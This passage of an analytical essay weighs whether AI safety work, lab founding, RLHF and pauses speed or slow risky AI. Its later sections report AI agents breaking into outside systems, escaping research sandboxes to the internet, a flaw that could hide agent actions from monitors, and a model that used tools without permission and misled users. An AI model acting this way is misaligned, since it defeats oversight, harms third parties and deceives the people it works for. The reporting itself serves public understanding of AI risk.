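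Emails released in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show how fear of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, led to the founding of OpenAI. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman told Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In June he proposed a laboratory with safety as "a first-class requirement", and by November he planned to require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

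OpenAI competed with DeepMind from the start. Just before OpenAI's launch in December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to its recruits, and the day after the launch OpenAI raised their salaries by $100,000 each. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and approved whatever pay it took to hire the best people. By early 2017, according to OpenAI's timeline, the company had realised that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. This conflicted with its aim, as a non-profit, to be free of any need to generate financial returns.

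How much this sped up AI depends on what would have happened without OpenAI. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman saying it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" and that people were afraid to talk to him about it. If so, one more well-funded laboratory made a large difference. But Google and Facebook were already spending so much on AI that Musk thought a pledge of $100 million would sound hopeless. Google's researchers also later invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. OpenAI probably brought such models to the public sooner than Google would have, though nobody knows how much sooner.

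The pattern repeated in 2021, when researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that concern about large-scale risks played some part in the founding of all three laboratories. They suspect that further warnings now lead few extra competitors to enter the field, because AI's potential gets so much publicity anyway.

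The founders' defence starts from Altman's premise that somebody will build powerful AI regardless. They argue that researchers therefore need access to the most capable models to study their dangers, and that a careful company at the frontier can show rivals and legislators which precautions are practical. Some evidence supports this. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its precautions to the results of tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year, and SB 53 now requires large developers to have one. Anthropic also withheld Mythos Preview and gave money to a network that supports regulation.

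The evidence against the defence comes from how laboratories act when caution would set them back. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. OpenAI was founded so that Google would not control AI alone, but by 2022 it was considering how to keep others out. In an email to the board that October, which Willison reposted, Altman proposed releasing a small model partly because this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Safety-minded laboratories have clearly influenced what their rivals publish, but there is much less evidence that they have made rivals accept a delay.

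### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016, modelled how competition affects caution. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
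- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e.

The letter e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

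Armstrong and colleagues looked for the safety levels at which no team could do better by changing only its own. These levels depend on what the teams know. One example has two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2.

If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose complete safety. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would win about 55 percent of the time instead of 50, but a tenth of those wins would end in disaster. Its chance of building a successful AI would therefore fall from 50 to 49 percent.

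If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability, so weaker teams take more risk. The overall risk of disaster is then one third.

If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader can be sure of winning only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. If it is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, its rival can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, and the rival prefers a one-in-five chance of success to losing. To prevent this, the leader cuts its own level to 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42 percent.

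The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. More information generally raises the risk, but the last row is an exception. When enmity is moderate and skill matters little, the risk is lower if teams know every team's capability than if they know only their own.

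In the model, information about who is ahead increases the danger. SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose their precautions and accidents, which could make it easier for rivals to trust each other. A public ranking of the most capable AI systems is closer to the kind of information that is dangerous in the model.

The model can also be used to test the founders' defence. When every capability is known, an ordinary third team raises the risk from 42 to 53 percent. If the newcomer instead always chooses complete safety, even when it is losing, the risk stays at 42 percent. Sometimes the newcomer is far enough ahead to win safely, but at other times an ordinary team takes extra risks to overtake it, and with these numbers the two effects cancel out. If one of the original two teams became that careful and nobody joined, the risk would fall to 17 percent. So in this example a newcomer does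 no harm as long as it stays careful, but reforming an existing laboratory does far more good.

These percentages are illustrative. The model has a single race with a single winner, and its teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. It also includes no reason why a team would consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the disaster is human extinction, most people would much prefer that a competitor succeed. That would mean a low e, which reduces the risk in every version of the model.

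### Talk of a race with China

In that model's terms, people who describe AI as a race that their side must not lose are raising e. Marc Andreessen came close to setting e at 1 when he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was China achieving global dominance. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) assesses the dangers of such rhetoric and of an actual race, including the incentive to cut corners.

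Much talk of an AI race never had a safety purpose. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, financed a website that warned Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". But people worried about AI's dangers have used the same language. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei called for tighter export controls on chips and, in 2024, for an alliance of countries that would develop AI quickly while holding rivals back. He wanted to keep authoritarian governments from getting powerful AI first. That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy. He then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres.

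Some of these warnings overstated what China was doing. In 2017 Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded this was a sales pitch. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and focuses on using AI throughout the economy. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, but their companies invest a fraction of what American companies do.

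An exaggerated warning can still come true if the other side responds to it. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes essays by British experts who raise this concern. There is a little evidence of such a response. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails.

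This is one anecdote, and the critics are not fully independent of one another, because Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research that Transformer's article draws on. The two countries would compete over chips and markets even if nobody called it a race. Opponents of regulation found talk of a race useful, but nobody has measured whether it made any laboratory work faster or less carefully.

### RLHF and the success of ChatGPT

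In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and choose the better ones, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second predicts people would choose. Paul Christiano began working on this at OpenAI in 2017 for safety reasons. He expected that people would have to teach powerful AI by evaluating what it did, and he wanted to get a simple version working so that researchers could study where it failed. A team led by his colleague Geoffrey Irving applied RLHF to language models, and others later built it into OpenAI's products.

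OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and Google's parent company reportedly declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT. If RLHF was responsible for this success, a safety technique set off intense commercial competition in AI.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work. He argued that more ambitious safety methods use many of the same ingredients, and that researchers learn more from building a simple solution than from theorising about its faults. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers would have worked nearly as well commercially, and that companies would soon have developed RLHF anyway. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

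Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared, disagreed in the comments. He considered RLHF the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and thought ChatGPT's effect on AI development was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano attributed more of ChatGPT's impact to its free, convenient chat format and to the public's failure to notice how much language models had already improved.

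They disagreed less once they compared totals. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2 to 5 percent. Christiano agreed that this was plausible and estimated that OpenAI could have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks by not releasing ChatGPT. Habryka still expected more harm, because he thought this money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment and might have made the race much worse.

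Two comparisons could help to isolate RLHF's contribution, but both are imperfect. OpenAI released text-davinci-002, which it trained to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly, and then text-davinci-003, which it trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen tests in which text-davinci-003 was modestly better, but the two models may also have differed in their underlying data. In the other comparison, one commenter found ChatGPT far better at conversation than text-davinci-002.

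The other comparison is with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023. Habryka took this as proof that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable, but he relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Guest and colleagues thought Microsoft's failure to use RLHF may have been good for the world, because Sydney's behaviour did little damage and alerted many people to a problem that RLHF might have hidden.

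Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or sped up AI. Christiano replied that getting results sooner matters in science, and that any harm from RLHF has to be weighed against its benefits. But the commenter was right that anyone who discounts the harm because others would soon have done the same work must also discount the benefit.

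A rough calculation supports Christiano's view. Suppose dangerous AI was ten years away and ChatGPT brought it four weeks closer. Safety researchers would lose about 0.8 percent of their remaining time. Even if RLHF caused all of that acceleration, it would only have to make the rest of their research more productive by about the same percentage to compensate. If ChatGPT brought dangerous AI a year closer, the required gain would be 11 percent, which is much harder to believe. Christiano was assessing his own career, so his estimate of a few days deserves some suspicion, but his critics would have to show a very large acceleration to establish that the work backfired.

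Other safety research besides RLHF also has commercial uses. Guest and colleagues cite researchers who increased how much text a model can handle at once and credited interpretability research, the study of how models work internally, with inspiring their method. They expect such accidental contributions to be small compared with the work of the many people trying to make AI more capable.

### The dangerous valley

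Safety work could also do harm by making a model just safe enough to release. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley problem. A developer does not release a very unsafe model, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too, and society benefits when it releases a very safe one. A model between these extremes can pose a risk that is low enough for the developer to accept but too high for everyone else.

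Suppose a company would earn $10 billion by releasing a model, and its customers would gain another $10 billion. A catastrophe would cost the company $20 billion and everyone else $200 billion. The company will release the model if the chance of a catastrophe is below 50 percent ($10 billion divided by $20 billion). Society as a whole gains only if that chance is below about 9 percent ($20 billion divided by $220 billion).

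| Chance of catastrophe | Does the company release the model? | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | no | 0 |
| 49% | yes | loss of $88 billion |
| 20% | yes | loss of $24 billion |
| 5% | yes | gain of $9 billion |

Safety work that reduces the risk from 60 to 20 percent therefore backfires, and further work that reduces it to 5 percent offsets the harm. A small improvement that brings the risk just below 50 percent does the most harm, much like the lowest harmful floor in the model by Laufer and colleagues.

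This assumes that the company would have held back the unsafe model. If it would have released the model at 60 percent risk anyway, out of carelessness or fear of a rival, society's expected loss would have been $112 billion, and lowering the risk to 20 percent would reduce that loss by $88 billion. The valley therefore arises with fairly cautious developers, who respond to risk but count only their own losses. Anthropic's decisions in 2026 fit the first half of the pattern, since it withheld Mythos Preview and released a similar model once it had safeguards. Whether the remaining risk was too high for society is unknown.

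Guest and colleagues suggest licensing as one remedy, because a regulator could refuse any release between 9 and 50 percent. They expect safety research to be very beneficial overall if institutions take precautions like these, and they don't suggest doing less of it.

### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, made a more sweeping argument. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk, which will improve her grip but cannot save her in the end. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. With the chalk, she will climb higher and may die, so it would be wrong to give it to her. Their case against AI safety measures has four premises:

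1. AI will fail at some point, which they define as causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome will be.
3. Safety measures mean that AI will be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make the world worse.

The argument doesn't apply to measures that don't help AI become more powerful. It applies only partly to measures that would make the eventual failure less severe, like handles on the rock face that the climber could grab as she falls.

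An example with invented numbers shows what the premises require. Suppose a failure in the first year would kill 10,000 people, and that this toll doubles every year as AI becomes more powerful. The table gives the expected deaths from the first failure only, because the argument is about that failure.

| Chance of failure each year | Expected deaths within 10 years | Expected deaths within 20 years |
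|---|---|---|
| 10% | 445,000 | 159 million |
| 5% | 340,000 | 209 million |
| 10% at first, then halving every year | 8,500 | 17,000 |

Cutting the risk from 10 to 5 percent saves lives over ten years but causes more deaths over twenty, because more of the failures happen late, when they are far worse. In the last row, where safety improves as fast as capability grows, the first premise is false. The chance that AI ever fails is only about 19 percent, however long people wait.

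Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep up, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and institutions, and each step toward near-perfect safety is harder than the last, whereas destruction requires no precision. They add that even if safety and danger stayed balanced on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous. They are right that if the yearly risk stops falling at some level above zero, a failure will eventually happen, but it could take a very long time. At a risk of one in a million a year, it would take almost 700,000 years for the chance of a failure to reach one half.

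A larger weakness is that the argument covers only the first failure. If AI development continued after each failure, withholding safety work would only add to the harm. In the table's example, halving the yearly risk would then halve the expected deaths over any period. Withholding safety work helps only if a small disaster makes people stop, or at least become much more careful. After their agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work, and further incidents followed. Nobody died in those attacks, so they are weak evidence of how people would respond to 10,000 deaths, but they give little reason to think that a modest failure would stop development.

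Cappelen and colleagues discuss this objection using the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. They reply that with AI the later disasters are not certain, and that an early one might lead to better protection. A good safety record might also attract investment and bring the worst disaster closer. Both effects are possible, but they depend on how people would react, and the four premises alone do not establish that.

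The second premise fails if early failures are already as bad as they can be. Cappelen and colleagues concede that once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher makes the fall no worse. If the first serious failure of AI could kill everyone, postponing it would give people more years to live and more time to prevent it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that some outcomes might be worse than extinction, such as an AI that tortured people forever. Anyone who relies on this answer has to show that safety measures make such an outcome more likely.

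Even if all four premises hold, they favour withholding the chalk only if the climber insists on going up. She could also climb down, and Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as a policy that might follow from their argument.

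## Pauses that may end in faster or less careful progress

Campaigners who want people to stop making AI more powerful usually ask for a pause, after which the work may resume. In March 2023 thousands of people, including many AI scientists, signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. The letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but no major laboratory did so.

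Later that year Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised an online debate about pausing. *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that surveys the debate, reports that all the participants thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible and whether it would help. None of them defended the simple six-month version, although many had signed the letter.

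Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in the debate that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. She expected that safety researchers would have to work with older models, that hardware would accumulate and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended, and that work would move to less careful developers. She was assessing the pause she thought governments would probably enact, which would cover only some Western countries and not restrict chip makers. The evidence for her three claims differs a good deal.

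### Would safety researchers learn less?

Belrose thinks safety research advances when researchers try something on a real model, see what goes wrong and correct it. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study. She thinks the theories they produced in that period achieved little and that some misled the field for years. Daniel Filan objected that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), one of her examples, got some things right, including the rough direction of later research.

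But during a pause, researchers would still have the best models that existed when it began, not just those of 2020. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, thought they could still learn a huge amount from the models of 2023. They would presumably learn less each year the pause continued, so Belrose's objection is stronger against a long pause than a short one.

The timing of a pause also matters. Some participants preferred a "surgical" pause that would start just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study. It would last no longer than the careful developers' lead over the careless ones. But perhaps nobody would recognise the right moment or know how large the lead is.

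Evidence from 2026 supports one of Belrose's arguments but weakens another. After its models broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. Developers evidently do discover new problems by running more capable models. But Belrose had also argued that alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, was going well. Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes had replied that a model might behave well towards people who have power over it while pursuing other goals. The break-ins show that good test results can be misleading, though they don't prove that the models had hidden goals.

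David Manheim, who supported a pause, concluded from the debate that most of the disagreement was about predictions, not values. People who expected alignment to be easy opposed pausing, and many pessimists were open to evidence that a particular system was safe.

### The arithmetic of hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is computing power that accumulates unused during a pause and can be applied at once when it ends. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had between 2006 and 2021. After a pause of t years, a developer with the same budget could use 2^(t/2.5) times as much computing power, or about 1.15 times as much after six months, 1.7 times after two years and 16 times after ten. Epoch AI has since estimated that performance per dollar improves by about 30 percent a year, which implies a doubling time of 2.6 years, close to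 Belrose's figure.

An increase of 15 percent is small compared with normal growth over six months. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grows by a factor of four to five a year, mostly because companies spend more. Better algorithms add to this. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated, with wide uncertainty, that the computing power needed for a given result in computer vision halves about every nine months. If training computation grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve at the rate they estimated, effective computing power grows by a factor of 3.2 every six months.

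The table shows how large the jump would be at these rates if some kinds of progress continued during a pause. The last column gives the share of the delay that would remain after the jump.

| What continues during the pause | Jump after 6 months | After 2 years | After 10 years | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips, at half the usual pace | 1.07× | 1.3× | 4× | 94% |
| Better chips | 1.15× | 1.7× | 16× | 88% |
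| Better chips and algorithms | 1.8× | 11× | about 165,000× | 48% |
| Better chips and algorithms, and growing spending | 3.2× | about 100× | not realistic | none |

If chips are the only thing that improves during a two-year pause, the pause ends in a jump worth about three months of ordinary progress, leaving a net delay of about 21 months. Belrose's figure of 16 for a ten-year pause is correct, but that jump is worth a little over a year of ordinary progress.

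Spending and algorithms therefore matter much more than the price of chips. A long pause would probably slow both. Companies would have less reason to buy chips they can't use for training, and chip makers would then have less money to develop better ones. Researchers would also find it harder to improve methods for large models if they weren't allowed to train any. But according to *Pause For Thought*, a pause would slow algorithmic progress only very slightly. If that is right, the third row is the most realistic, and about half the delay would disappear.

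The danger is that AI catches up too quickly after a pause, though even in the worst row it does not become more powerful than it would have been without one. Suppose developers pause for two years and then progress at twice the usual speed for the next two. Their models are less capable than they would have been until the end of the fourth year, when they reach the same level. Safety researchers get two extra years with the old models but only half the usual time with each new one. The pause backfires if the faster progress does more harm than the extra time prevents.

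Belrose thought that was likely because she attributed almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI to sudden jumps. Someone who thinks the danger depends mainly on how capable AI is and how well people have prepared for it would draw the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic.

A government could also end the pause gradually by limiting the computation used in each training run and doubling that limit every six months. A sixteenfold increase would then take two years. Belrose doubted that politicians would manage such a careful schedule. She also pointed out that cheaper chips would make existing models more capable, because developers could afford to have them attempt a problem many times and check their own work. A limit also becomes harder to enforce as chips get cheaper, because more people can afford to break it.

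### Who would keep working?

According to Belrose, the least cautious researchers would move to countries without a pause, or join illegal laboratories that rented computers abroad. As those countries caught up, they would put pressure on the paused countries to resume, perhaps suddenly. The earlier cases of displacement suggest that a laboratory is harder to move than a test car, but rivals already working abroad wouldn't need to move. In the simplest example, from *Pause For Thought*, America pauses for six months and China does not, which leaves America where it started and China six months further along.

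Manheim tried to address this by proposing that governments pause only until they had set up an agency to monitor the most capable models, and restrict chip exports only to countries that neither cooperated nor created their own regulator. He cited the treaties limiting nuclear weapons and the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning as evidence that countries can restrain themselves. Gerald Monroe replied that many countries had built nuclear weapons anyway, and convinced Manheim that a full moratorium was harder to achieve than he had thought. Manheim still believed that imperfect treaties usually do some good.

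Karnofsky would have preferred a worldwide pause that also covered new chips and algorithms, but he didn't expect one, so he considered two imperfect versions. In the first, Congress bans training runs larger than those behind the current best models, with broad public support. He thought this would probably be good even if no other country had joined, domestic enforcement was weak at first, and chips and algorithms kept improving. He reasoned that such a law would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger, which could lead to better enforcement and more work on protection.

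In the second version, a president pauses AI by executive orders that the next president will probably cancel. Karnofsky thought this would be bad because careful people might stop working on AI while careless ones continued, and progress could be much faster than before once the orders lapsed. He had little confidence in either judgement. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

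Karnofsky's two examples have the same gaps in coverage and differ mainly in how much political support they have. If he is right, a pause with such gaps can still help as long as people expect it to last and become stricter.

### Could a pause become permanent?

Matthew Barnett worried that a pause might never end. He gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. In 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear accident, Germany suspended some of its reactors for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close all of the country's reactors. A pause on AI could also become permanent if developers had to prove that a system was safe, which Barnett knew of no way to do. A growing overhang might also make politicians more afraid to end the pause.

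Barnett expected a long pause to require increasingly intrusive policing. If an international agreement raised the price of computing elevenfold, and that price then halved every 2.5 years, ordinary progress would cancel the increase in less than nine years. Anyone who wanted to maintain the pause would then have to restrict chips further and monitor research on algorithms, which small groups can do on their own computers. He feared that only a worldwide police state could keep this up for more than a few decades.

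The survey dismisses this fear as silly, since treaties usually fail because countries don't sign or obey them, and voters would stop supporting a ban that affected their own laptops. It does treat losing what AI could offer as a real concern. It estimates about a 20 percent chance that AI will destroy the world, but more than a 50 percent chance that, without AI, the next hundred years would end in mass death or severe social decline. These are guesses, but they show how a pause could prevent accidents and still leave people worse off. The survey nevertheless says that short, well-designed pauses could greatly improve the odds.

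### Does campaigning for a pause damage other laws?

Holly Elmore argued in the debate that supporters of a pause should take their case to the public, because most people in Western countries dislike AI. She later led protests outside Meta's office in San Francisco. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop construction of new data centres.

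In *Press Play To Continue*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that such campaigns do harm even if their bills fail. Moderate politicians can show that they are not against technology by condemning a moratorium, and some Democrats did so within hours, calling the bill "idiocy". Leicht also thought the bill could not make a milder proposal look reasonable, as campaigners often hope an extreme one will, because no moderates were offering a milder pause.

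Leicht also expected a successful campaign to produce the wrong law. A coalition worried about jobs, electricity and the power of technology companies could agree on stopping construction in the United States, but it would probably put off the hard part, an international treaty. Chips, money and researchers would then move to another country that might be less democratic.

Belrose's overhang argument applies differently to a moratorium on data centres than to one on training. Under a data-centre moratorium, developers could still train models in existing data centres, and less American computing power would build up for a later jump. But if construction moved abroad, the overhang could build up there. Leicht thought there was almost no overhang in 2026, because developers were using new techniques about as soon as their computers could run them. He did not want to risk creating one.

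He preferred to start with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, then add independent auditors, and then have governments fix the specific faults the auditors found. The path from SB 53 to the House draft is close to this.

By December 2026, the damage Leicht predicted had not appeared in the main federal bill. Trahan was making the FRONTIER Act stricter, and Micah Lasher had won his New York primary after supporting a moratorium on data centres. The Democratic victories in November may have hidden some harm, and a primary for a safe Manhattan seat is weak evidence about Congress as a whole. Still, the moratorium campaign did not stop more moderate proposals from advancing.

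### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins, antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses. Almost all scientists seem to have complied. The following February about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments.

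The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years as the expected dangers failed to appear. Genetic engineering then advanced quickly. Researchers produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982. Some of this work might have come a few months earlier without the pause, but there is no sign that researchers became careless in trying to catch up.

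Local resistance did not drive the field away for long either. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at its universities for several months, then allowed them under a local safety law. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

The 1974 pause was narrow and short, and the biologists who called for it would have done the experiments themselves. The US government's later pause on gain-of-function research was harder to end. In October 2014 the government stopped releasing new funds for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to transmit among mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding for such experiments to stop voluntarily.

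The pause initially halted 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them. Five of the ten concerned MERS, which was killing people at the time, so the pause had interrupted some work that officials considered important for public health. This loss counts against any benefit of the pause, but the exemptions limited it. Some critics later claimed that the pause pushed coronavirus research to Wuhan, but the American grant that supported work there began four months before the pause.

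In December 2017 the government ended the pause and introduced a special review for the most dangerous proposals. Within about a year it had approved two projects on bird flu. The research did not surge, but few proposals went through the review, and critics complained that the process was secretive. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding for this kind of dangerous work. The three-year pause had given officials time to write rules but had not settled which experiments were worth the risk.

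These cases count against the idea that researchers always rush once a pause ends. They are much weaker evidence about overhang, because the biologists were not competing to use a large stock of machines that had become cheaper during the pause.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

Karnofsky thought the most practical compromise was for companies to say in advance which dangers would make them pause. Anthropic did this in its 2023 policy, which included a promise to stop scaling up its models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

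The new condition resembles a surgical pause, in which the leading developer uses its lead to work on safety. But if several companies are almost level, none has a lead to use, and all may continue even though they think doing so is unsafe. The same problem arises in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a leader whose rivals know its capability can take only the safety precautions that its lead allows.

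Dropping the promise did not mean that Anthropic would never stop work, and within six months the company had paused some of its training.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

The pauses of 2026 followed the discovery that AI agents had broken into outside systems. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code and checked the remaining work case by case, as it describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

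On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. That meant it had to slow development until stronger safeguards were ready. It also told the White House that the release would be late, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

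Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller runs and tests continued, partly to check the new safeguards.

It used the time to isolate untrusted programs from the internet and from each other. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough systems. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

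OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, about eight months of progress would offset that increase. The hardware progress that creates an overhang can also pay for safeguards, if developers choose to use the savings that way.

Anthropic's pauses were also partial. In July it had disclosed break-ins by its models, and on 4 August the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during another test. In both cases the testers had deliberately switched off the model's cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly paused its own tests.

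The company also stopped using some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. According to OODA Loop's summary, it had resumed most reinforcement learning by 31 August, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. Reuters reported that outside testing had resumed with new safeguards, although Gizmodo found no date for the resumption in the company's post.

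Some of Anthropic's safety work began before the incidents, so the pauses don't explain every improvement announced in August. According to Gizmodo, the company began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in early April, and gave this work priority over research where necessary.

### What happened after work resumed

OpenAI later said that it restarted its large training run on 28 August, after introducing stricter requirements, and continued to hold back some smaller experiments. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and called it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". Only a few partners got access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, according to Fortune (2026).

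On 20 September, just over three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access despite the new safeguards. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. This time teams of AI agents tried to escape from the research environments and found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them reach the live internet.

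OpenAI fixed the faults it had found, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. The pause had lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents had also discovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI told Brotli's developers, who released corrected versions, so the pause also benefited people unconnected with OpenAI's training.

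Outsiders could confirm only part of this. In October, METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses from a trial review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

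Rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training. But a company can't develop a leading model in a few weeks, so these launches don't show that OpenAI's pauses made anyone else work faster.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

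During the September pause, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The cancellation applied only to that model and did not halt training. OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to persist when it met an obstacle. In tests, it tried to use tools without permission and was more likely to mislead users about what it had done, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026).

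Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to users. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* noted that the announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an embarrassing time to withdraw a product.

In the tests, some safety measures that had improved in GPT-6 Astra worsened in the next version. The change in design is a simpler explanation than haste after OpenAI's August pause, because a model trained not to give up may also keep going when it should stop. No public evidence links the fault to time lost in the pause. Origo adds that OpenAI may train the underlying model further and use it in later products, so the cancellation may turn out to be a delay.

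OpenAI had hardly slowed its other releases. Gangwar (2026) described the pace as breakneck in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noting that OpenAI had launched two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation.

### Did the predicted backfires occur?

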